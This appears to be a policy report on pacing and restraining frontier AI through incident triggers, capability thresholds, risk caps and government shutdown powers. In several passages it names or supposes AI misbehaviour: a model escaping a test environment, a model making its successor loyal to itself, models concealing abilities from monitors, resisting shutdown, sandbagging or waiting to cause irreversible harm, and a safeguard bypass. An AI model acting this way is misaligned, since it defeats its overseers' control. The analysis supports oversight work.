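| EU AI Act | Harm in all four categories of serious incident | A partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, or loss of control |

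Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights also counts, but only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In October a White House task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that an official was then assigned to design the process.

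The next step up is an investigation, which makes sense when an event was serious, or nearly was, and nobody outside the company can tell why it happened. GovAI wants independent investigators to examine such cases, and wants developers to preserve specified data, fix the failures and share the lessons with competitors. It argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 found concrete lessons but were too narrow to answer important questions. A bipartisan bill in November proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

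Suspending the model involved in an incident slows a company down, which a report or investigation doesn't do by itself. The AI Kill Switch Act shows how suspension might work. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that one of the listed events had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to cut off users, stop running the model or shut it down, in proportion to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not pause the order. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

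The same list of events would also require a company to file a report within 15 days. The bill therefore has a single threshold for its mildest and harshest measures, and the Secretary decides how severe the response should be. A law with a separate threshold for each response would be more predictable, but it would also give companies more thresholds to dispute.

An industry-wide limit is the strongest of the four responses and the only one that directly slows the whole frontier. Suspending one company's model could let its rivals catch up. An order under Lieu's bill binds only the company whose system was involved. Chatham House comes closer to an industry-wide limit. It wants governments to have contingency powers that activate automatically under set conditions and permit temporary restrictions, subject to the courts, and it wants companies to agree on red lines that would lead them to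 shut down models together.

Since a general limit punishes companies that did nothing wrong, its trigger should depend on the cause of an incident as well as the damage. Suppose a model tried to make its successor loyal to itself, and investigators traced this to a training method that every large company uses. A regulator would then have good reason to stop all of them from using new models for AI research until somebody fixed the method. If the cause was one company's badly configured server, suspending that company's model would be enough. In a catastrophe there might be no time to find the cause first, so a regulator could begin with a short general halt.

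Rules can base responses on factors other than severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows the phases of an epidemic and matches different measures to each, from early monitoring to audits and recertification. The phases apply to a type of incident rather than a single event, and a type can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. This approach could catch a series of small failures, none of which would justify a suspension on its own.

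### What near misses change

A rule triggered only by harm cannot take effect until somebody has been hurt. If near misses also count, it can take effect before then, but officials have to judge what harm an event could have caused instead of adding up the actual damage. The visa applications caused almost no damage, and whether they were a near miss depends on what the same model might have done with a different form, such as one that authorizes a payment.

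To test this kind of judgment, Gomez and colleagues designed an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied it to ten documented cases. It escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One alert concerned a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database. The actual harm rated 2 to 3 on a five-point scale but could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the flaw, and the procedure's near-miss step flagged the case. But the procedure discarded an alleged plot involving the poison ricin, even though the researchers had labeled that case a near miss, so including near misses does not guarantee that officials will act on them.

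The procedure requires immediate escalation, without any assessment of harm, if a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody has stolen a model's weights, or if a developer has lost control of a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues think such triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. For example, a developer may know that its model helped with a weapon but never learn what the user did next.

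If near misses count as incidents, drafters must also decide how to treat safety tests. Testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, and a company that faced suspension whenever they succeeded would have a reason to test less. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". But the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so an escape probably falls outside that exclusion. However, it does not define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that an escape during a test is still excluded. GovAI would cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A drafter could reconcile the two approaches by exempting whatever stays inside the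 test environment and counting anything that affects the outside world.

### When the first serious incident cannot be undone

The obvious weakness of an incident trigger is that it may take a disaster to set it off. That is tolerable with oil spills, because Congress can pass a better law before the next one, but not with AI if the first serious incident is permanent. A government can order a company to shut down a model, but the order won't affect copies that thieves have already put on their own machines, and no order can recall a virus that a model helped someone make and release. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of recovery: containing the event, regaining control, repairing the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state. A rule that takes effect only after an incident is of little use if the first two have become impossible.

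Lieu's bill would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident, but an escaped model might need only hours to copy itself. The response could then come too late, even if the damage was reversible at first.

Defenders reply that smaller incidents will come first. Weak models make clumsy mistakes before stronger ones make dangerous mistakes, and a regulator can tighten the rules after each. Near misses strengthen this reply. Suppose that each failure of some type causes serious harm with probability p, and that companies report a share d of the failures that do not. The chance that a regulator hears about a near miss before the first serious harm is

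d(1 − p) / (d(1 − p) + p).

If one failure in ten causes serious harm and companies report half of the others, there is an 82% chance that a reported failure will trigger tightening before the first serious harm. If companies report only a tenth of them, the chance drops to 47%. A trigger that counts only serious harm acts too late to prevent the first instance. The defenders' case therefore depends heavily on good reporting, though companies may have reasons not to report.

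The formula also assumes that p stays the same. More capable models could turn a larger share of failures into disasters, and a model that understood the rule might avoid small incidents until it could cause an irreversible one. The defenders' reply is convincing for accidents that recur in milder forms, but not for a model that deliberately behaves well until it can cause irreversible harm. A restriction meant for that danger has to start without waiting for an incident.

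### Rules aimed at the last incident

A dramatic event can also lead legislators to ban exactly what just happened. After a hack, they might require better isolation of test environments but not restrict automated AI research, which may be more dangerous. Birkland's later work explains part of the difficulty. He once thought that an event's causes would be clearer if it happened in a definite place and time. He now argues that large events become symbols, and that each side in the debate gives them whatever meaning suits its existing goals.

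Supporters of incident triggers answer that this is another reason to write the rule beforehand, when nobody knows which incident will come. A trigger can name a kind of failure rather than a particular event. Investigators can then look for the same cause elsewhere, as EU rules already require banks to do when they group computer failures with a common cause. Lieu's bill partly supports their argument. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to two recent incidents, but the text also covers models that, outside structured testing, hide their abilities from monitors or resist shutdown, even if they have hacked nobody. But the bill deals with models that have already misbehaved and would not slow the development of the next one, and Moran, who introduced it with Lieu, said that AI was going to keep advancing,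 "and it should".

Some harms never produce a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This situation has no start date to report and no single conversation to investigate. A rule that treated all of it as one incident would be triggered permanently, while a rule that looked at each conversation separately would never be triggered. The researchers' alternative is an indicator trigger, in which regulators would track the rate of such harm and step in when it rises abnormally, much as banks do with fraud losses.

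## The case for measured thresholds

A regulator who tracks a rate, as banks do with fraud losses, can act before anything dramatic happens. Other quantities, such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, change before anyone is hurt. People who favor measured thresholds think restrictions should depend on conditions rather than dates, but should not have to wait for harm.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) names three abilities that safe development depends on: making new capabilities safe, tracking and forecasting risk, and holding capabilities back when safety requires it. A measured threshold connects them. Assessors track the risk, and development slows or stops when the risk gets too high and resumes once safety work has caught up.

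### From conditional pauses to if-then commitments

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, the main alternative to a fixed pause was a conditional one. Developers would have to stop improving a system once standard tests showed that it had reached a certain level of risk, with some margin for error. They could continue only after producing enough evidence that the feared harm would not occur. One version used tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A company would have to pause when its model could do, for example, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

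A later pause would give researchers more powerful models to study, and it might last longer because clearer evidence of danger should make people more willing to stop. Companies would have less reason to resist a conditional pause, since it would not make them give up anything they were already doing. But such a pause is harder to explain than a simple ban and gives companies more to manipulate. Critics also pointed out that governments need years to negotiate a treaty, so they could not wait for a failed test before starting.

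Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. They take the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the developer needs more time to prepare Y, it delays deployment or development until Y is in place.

People who expect models to become dangerous soon can support such a commitment because it will soon bring safeguards, and people who expect the danger never to arrive can support it because it will require little beyond the tests. IFP makes the same argument about automated AI research, where a concrete threshold lets people agree on a rule even if they disagree about how much automation is possible and how far it would speed up progress.

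By the time of Karnofsky's primer, three companies had published fairly detailed policies along these lines. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four risk categories. It would not deploy a model that still rated high after safeguards, and would not continue developing one that still rated critical. Anthropic required stricter security and safeguards at each successive capability level. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but chose the safeguards case by case. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

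### How one commitment would work

Karnofsky calls a capability that activates a commitment a tripwire. His main example is a model that could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make them. A model reaches this tripwire when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

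In the ideal test, determined people with some time and money but no relevant expertise would try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers would compare how often they succeeded. Nobody could run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with something harmless, such as a pathogen that does not spread among humans. Or a human expert could play the part of a future model and advise volunteers over Slack. This would show where beginners need help, though it would not measure any real model. Testers could then put the volunteers' questions to a model and compare its answers with the expert's. Most tests in use in 2024 were much simpler quizzes on chemistry or biology.

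A model that does badly on these quizzes probably cannot guide a novice through making a weapon, which is harder than answering questions about biology, but a good score does not show that it can. Once a model does well on the easy tests, its developer has to run more expensive ones or act as if the model had reached the tripwire. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

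The commitment requires two safeguards for a model at the tripwire. The developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice, and must store it so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. Neither safeguard is enough alone, because users have found ways to talk models out of the refusals companies train into them, and anyone who has the weights can remove that training altogether. To check the deployment safeguards, a team of testers, perhaps from outside the company, would try to extract the advice and approve the safeguards only if the team failed.

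A developer that cannot provide both safeguards may not deploy the model or even keep a copy of it. Karnofsky says this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire. The commitment therefore needs a buffer, so that it takes effect when the dangerous capability is near but not yet present. If scores on a relevant test rise by three points a month and the safeguards take five months to build, the developer must start building them at least 15 points below the tripwire, or earlier if progress might speed up.

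Companies can plan for a threshold without knowing exactly when they will reach it. A company that expects its models to reach the threshold in two years knows roughly how long it has to improve its security. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level in time.

### Using measurements to control speed

An if-then commitment either applies to a model or does not, whereas several proposals from 2026 would use measurements to adjust the speed of development continuously. Leicht describes pacing as the idea that AI development should go faster when people are comfortable with security and society's resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. He complains that nobody knows how to put this into practice, and expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version if nobody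 works out a better one first.

One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would pace AI development by regulating how companies use their computing power. A company would have to devote at least 70% to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors would measure the capabilities of the company's models, including unreleased ones, and the government would adjust the minimums in response. Small adjustments would have large effects. Raising the customer minimum from 70% to 72% would cut the share left for capability research by two-fifths, from 5% to 3%.

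A company could get around the customer minimum by selling access to a partner that uses the model to generate training data and sends it back. The project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

The minimum share of computing power for safety research depends on publication because most research helps with both safety and capability, and a regulator would struggle to separate them. A company that used this share for capability research would fund all the work and then hand the results to its competitors. However, the company might keep its best algorithms out of safety experiments to prevent leaks, which would make the experiments less relevant. The project would start with a minimum of about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and move to 25% only once the scheme was producing safety progress without too much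 capability progress. Even then it expects some leakage, and its modeling assumes that the published safety work advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing power on capability research would.

The project also uses a threshold to set the latest point at which such strict limits should start. It is confident that the limits would be worthwhile once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

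Another control, which elifland and romeo call a freeze, caps the capability of models used in AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could hold such a cap constant only if it were fairly high. IFP would apply thresholds to the research itself, but it leaves open whether they should depend on the speed of the research or the kind of capability it aims at. It doesn't want jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos to happen every week or every day.

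### A limit on risk itself

The AI Futures Project regards all these quantities as stand-ins for risk, and in August it thought a direct limit on risk was the best system in principle. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require it to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Companies could meet the limit without slowing down if they reduced the risk another way, such as by using algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer.

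The 1% comes from illustrative guesses. The project supposes that AI at full speed would take 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The limit on risk might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, there would be 54 monthly risks. Treating them as independent gives a total of

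1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%,

which is close to the 40% target. But pacing is supposed to make this period longer. Over 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of just under 0.6% a month. A monthly cap therefore does not limit the total risk unless somebody also limits how long companies may run it or lowers the cap as the period lengthens.

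A 1% cap is also extremely permissive by the standards of other industries. The project compares it with the Federal Aviation Administration's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour. Even so, according to the project, companies might find it extremely difficult to get down to 1% while AI was changing so fast.

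Amodei's November essay proposes a rule that does not depend on estimating the probability of catastrophe. As Lifland quotes it, the rule would stop companies from training or releasing models above a set capability level "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A company whose models became much better at hacking would have to stop unless it had also improved its safeguards and its protection against theft. Amodei would also require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, which would give regulators some of the information they need. "Corresponding" would be hard to define, because testers can score a model's hacking ability but there is no agreed scale for safety. Somebody would have to judge how much better the safeguards must be after a given gain in capability.

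### Inputs, test scores and expert estimates

Drafters can choose among three main kinds of indicator: inputs such as computing power, scores on tests, and experts' estimates of risk. In comments to a California working group, LawAI (2025) recommended that the criteria for which models a rule covers should track risk, resist circumvention, and be clear and flexible. The same standards are useful for choosing a trigger, and none of the three indicators meets all of them.

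Computing power gives an early signal because a regulator can ask a company, before training begins, how much it plans to use. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure computing power from features such as operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. A RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, finds that trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware.

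But computing power is only loosely related to danger. Two models trained with the same amount of it may differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come after initial training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks or let it use more computing power to produce each answer. A threshold based on the computing power used in initial training would miss those gains.

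How a company divides its computing power shows more than the total does about how fast its models are likely to improve, but it is harder to audit. Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job it runs and count anything that advances capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. In their illustrative example, capability research takes 64% of the computing power and serving customers takes 19%. They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15% limit on capability research could be using 21%.

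A model can be tested only after it has been trained, but test scores show what that particular model can do. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them, and that test questions often end up in training data. A law that names one test could be obsolete soon after it takes effect, so an agency would need the power to replace tests. It could change the questions every month or keep them under strict control. Capability scores also leave out safeguards, and a strong model that is well protected may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download.

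Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of sudden jumps in capability is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Companies can best measure the share of research that AI does, but they may not want to publish a number that could help competitors or attract regulators.

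Expert estimates of risk are closest to what a pacing rule is meant to control. Experts can make them before a company trains a model, and can take safeguards, security and the company's plans into account. But outsiders have little means of checking them. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem with forecasts of when AI will match humans across most work. Changing how a survey frames the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, and people with similar training in the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

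Under a risk cap, such disagreements could determine whether a company may continue. Suppose one assessor puts a company's risk at 0.3% a month and another at 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.65%, which exceeds a 1% limit. If the more optimistic assessor gets 80% of the weight, the average falls to 0.84% and the company may continue.

A rule can use more than one indicator. LawAI calls computing power an excellent initial filter and capability tests a particularly promising complement. A regulator could test only the models above a computing threshold, then ask for a full risk assessment of those that did worryingly well. Sarma and colleagues also think that comparing several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. Drafters would still have to decide what the rule does when the signals conflict. Restricting development on any one alarming signal will cause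 more false alarms, while requiring all the signals to agree would let a company avoid the restriction by keeping just one of them low.

### Would a threshold ever stop anyone?

Companies wrote the first thresholds for themselves, and they are now trying to influence the legal ones. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposal to Congress that Politico obtained. Under the proposal, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures match the ones in California's SB 53, so Anthropic did not invent them to suit itself. But they are high enough that, on a literal reading, the government could not block a model that it expected to kill 40 people.

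Karnofsky sees voluntary commitments as prototypes that let companies find out which tests and safeguards are practical, so that regulators can then adopt and enforce the ones that work. Regulators will probably need the companies' knowledge to write good tests, but a legislature can still choose the level of risk it will accept. IFP wants CAISI to develop guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth, which would give legislators a source of advice outside the companies.

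Thresholds also fail if testers miss a capability. A model may do better with different prompts or extra tools than it did in the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested. Setting the threshold below the dangerous level, as a buffer, helps if the score is a little too low. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect deliberate underperformance by giving a model extra training on the task. Neither remedy works if nobody has thought to test for the dangerous capability.

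Some people who want AI development to slow down distrust thresholds for another reason. A company gives up nothing today by promising to stop later, and it may expect that it can always argue it has not yet reached the threshold. Even if it does stop, it may plan to make only a quick fix before resuming.

Westover (2026) develops this worry in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the AI Futures Project's blog. The post argues against a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they are not convinced. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Rivals and foreign governments also have little reason to believe a promise to stop in the future, whereas a company that slows down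 now shows that it is serious.

Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. Westover would first restrict computing power or the use of recent models in AI research, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. In August, the AI Futures Project had warned that a risk cap would need more preparation than its other options. On 1 December, Lifland cited Westover's post to explain why the project disagreed with Amodei about thresholds.

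Parts of this criticism apply only to narrow rules. Westover objects that blocking dangerous deployments doesn't stop thieves from stealing a model or the methods for building it. Karnofsky's commitment covers the theft of a model because it includes storage, and Amodei's principle covers training and security. A larger buffer would let developers slow down earlier, but it would also hold back more models that turn out to be harmless. As for credibility, a company that already has to devote 5% of its computing power to published safety work has given up computing power it could have used elsewhere, and its auditors gain practice before the limits tighten.

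The problem of proving safety is harder to answer because it affects how a restriction ends. If testers can show that a model has reached a tripwire but nobody can show that the safeguards are good enough, strict auditors would have to keep the restriction indefinitely, while lenient ones would lift it without good evidence. Even with accurate capability tests, a threshold rule is therefore only as good as the methods for judging safeguards.

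Westover's argument is compatible with making the pace of AI depend on risk. Westover argues that existing evidence, including the Hugging Face break-in and security failures at AI companies, shows that continuing at full speed is unsafe. If so, the condition for slowing down has been met, and a threshold set at the right level would take effect immediately.

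## The case for combining a schedule with standby powers

A legislature can pass one law that sets a modest calendar rule for every frontier model and lets officials tighten it immediately when something goes wrong. The calendar rule delays every model, including those in which nobody has noticed a problem. Officials can use the standby power to address dangers that a fixed date doesn't account for.

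A fixed schedule and standby powers each make the other easier to accept. A waiting period gives investigators time to find out whether an alarm is real before the company deploys the model. And if officials can lengthen the wait for a dangerous model, the standard wait can be shorter, which reduces the delay for harmless ones. Amodei's proposed law combines the two, with 60 to 90 days as a starting point and an agency that could add more. So does a proposed ballot measure described by California's Legislative Analyst's Office. Under that measure, a new state commission would receive notice before a company expanded its AI's capabilities and could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. It could also issue emergency orders to deal with imminent catastrophic harm.

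### Preparing to slow down before deciding to

People who disagree about whether to slow AI down today can still agree that a government should be able to. IFP thinks nobody should decide lightly to slow the frontier, because more capable AI could bring economic growth and cures for diseases. But it wants the government to prepare now to slow AI if necessary, because the public and politicians will demand action if serious harm begins, and an unprepared government may do something crude. IFP's example is a proposed ban on AI data centers, which would slow AI research but also deprive people of computing power they could use to solve other problems.

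Much of the preparation is technical. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to set up a consortium to develop ways to verify how companies use their computing power, and eventually to build a data center that inspectors could check completely. Without such tools, officials could order a company to limit automated AI research but could not tell whether it had obeyed. In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reviewed IFP's ideas and concluded that the fewer options people have for dealing with recursive self-improvement, the worse the outcomes will be.

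The argument can be put as a rough inequality. Suppose that preparing costs c a year, that in any year there is a probability p that the government will need to act quickly, and that acting quickly rather than late prevents harm worth L. Suppose also that there is a probability q that somebody misuses the new powers and does harm worth M. Preparation is then worthwhile if

pL > c + qM.

If misuse were impossible, the $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI would pay for itself given a 1% yearly chance of preventing $8.4 billion in damage. Supporters of standby powers point to the low cost, c, while people who distrust governments worry about the expected harm from misuse, qM. IFP shares some of that worry, since one of its five criteria for any policy in this area is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

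Legislators also face the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thought that detailed AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless compliance work and missed the most important risks. A standby power partly avoids the dilemma because a legislature can grant it before knowing what the danger will look like, but it gives the official who fills in the details a lot of discretion.

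### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A government without a purpose-built power may use whatever law is available. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release, said that the United States had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The order had that effect, but the press release misdescribes the order itself.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend access to the two models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the directive. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because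 it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access under the directive, Fortune (2026) reported.

According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, allowing the model to find security vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm considers the government's action the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The department lifted the controls later in June, so they lasted at most 18 days.

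The episode shows that a government can stop a model quickly even without a pacing law, since Anthropic announced the shutdown on the day of the directive. But the restriction was poorly matched to the danger, because it depended on nationality and the fault was in the model's safeguards, which an American could get around as easily as a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept their access. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

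### Who could stop a model, and on what grounds

By the end of November 2026, members of Congress and a panel of experts in California had both set out powers for this purpose. The table compares them with Anthropic's proposal and with China's emergency guidelines for generative AI.

| Proposal or rule | Who decides | Grounds | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has occurred | In proportion to the incident | Company can ask for reconsideration or go to court |
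| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Until the risk has passed | Expedited hearing, then federal courts |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency that the company refuses to contain | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle |
| Amodei's June proposal | Federal government | Outside testing shows unacceptable risk | No period stated | Protections against favoritism |
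| China's guidelines | AI provider responds first | Type and severity of incident | Until recovery begins | Provider assesses its own response |

The two House bills differ most in what an official has to show. Under Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, an incident must already have happened. The FRONTIER Act requires only a sufficiently serious and imminent risk, so the Commerce Secretary could act before the first disaster but would have to predict it. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill uses the same threshold of harm for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53.

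The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary defend that prediction. According to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors, a developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have the burden of justifying the order. The developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on how the Secretary had used the power. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

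Lieu's bill, read literally, leaves out any model too new to have been on sale, including the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it, the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, that companies offer to others, and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. This gap matters for a combined rule because a model in a waiting period would usually be too new to meet the revenue threshold. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write detailed rules on which models and incidents count, but an agency cannot normally change a threshold that Congress has put in a statute.

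On 19 November, Lori Trahan published a revised plan for the FRONTIER Act, but the bill's new text had not appeared a week later. The SAFE AI Act, outlined the same day, comes closest of the federal bills to combining a schedule with standby powers, because it includes limits on capability growth and emergency powers. But the emergency powers would start more than a year before most of the other measures, so they would at first operate largely on their own.

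Not every plan includes a stop order. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, much as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check those safeguards while developers were still building the models. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties. The framework relies on examiners because after an incident it is too late to prevent the harm, but it gives them no power to shut a model down if the company ignores them.

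California's plan is broader. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes recommendations that the state published on 18 November after consulting four outside experts and its Office of Emergency Services. Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could also cap both the development and the use of recursive self-improvement. The cap deals most clearly with pace because it would slow the making of new dangerous systems, while a shutdown order stops one that exists.

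The plan includes ways that officials might learn they need to act. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state might assign auditors to companies, because auditors have a reason to please a company that hires them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

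None of this was law, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", but his promise, as CalMatters quoted it, did not mention the cap. Congress could also stop California from setting its own rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting, whereas Trahan's November plan would leave stricter state laws in force. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws.

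Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government would have to consider the results before blocking a model. Amodei would allow blocking only for the four risks that the tests cover, so an official could not block a model for its political opinions, for example. His June essay covered only deployment, but by November he had added training and internal use.

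### China's four phases

China has begun to apply its general emergency system to AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Authorities have used this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for mass monitoring and prevention.

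In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI that use the same four phases. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, AI service providers should prepare for emergencies, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly when an emergency occurs and assess their response afterwards. The company therefore notices the problem and responds first, whereas under the American bills an official issues an order.

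The guidelines tell companies to prepare, but Zhang and colleagues consider China's mechanisms for reducing catastrophic risk during research and development underdeveloped. Existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and security. Zhang and colleagues compare the measures they want to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses. Regulators would require developers to adopt if-then commitments. Developers would test their models at set intervals, and the results would determine what happens next. This combines a calendar with an indicator trigger.

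A voluntary version already exists. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with yellow lines and red lines. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on releasing the model or developing it further.

### An official's choice or an automatic response

The American proposals in the table are standby authorities, which an official may choose whether to use. The developers' precautions in Zhang and colleagues' plan are pre-committed responses, in which the developer has said in advance what it will do at each threshold. A combined law can contain both, so its drafters have to decide which restrictions should depend on someone's judgment.

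A response set in advance is usually faster. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and choose a remedy. If the law already specified the remedy, the Secretary could skip the last two steps.

An automatic rule and an official with discretion make different mistakes. Suppose ten incidents meet a law's definition, but only three reveal a serious danger. An automatic rule restricts the company all ten times, seven of them needlessly. An official who judges each case correctly 80% of the time would on average impose 1.4 needless restrictions and miss 0.6 real dangers. That is 5.6 fewer needless restrictions but 0.6 more missed dangers, so the automatic rule is better only if a missed danger is more than about nine times as bad as a needless restriction.

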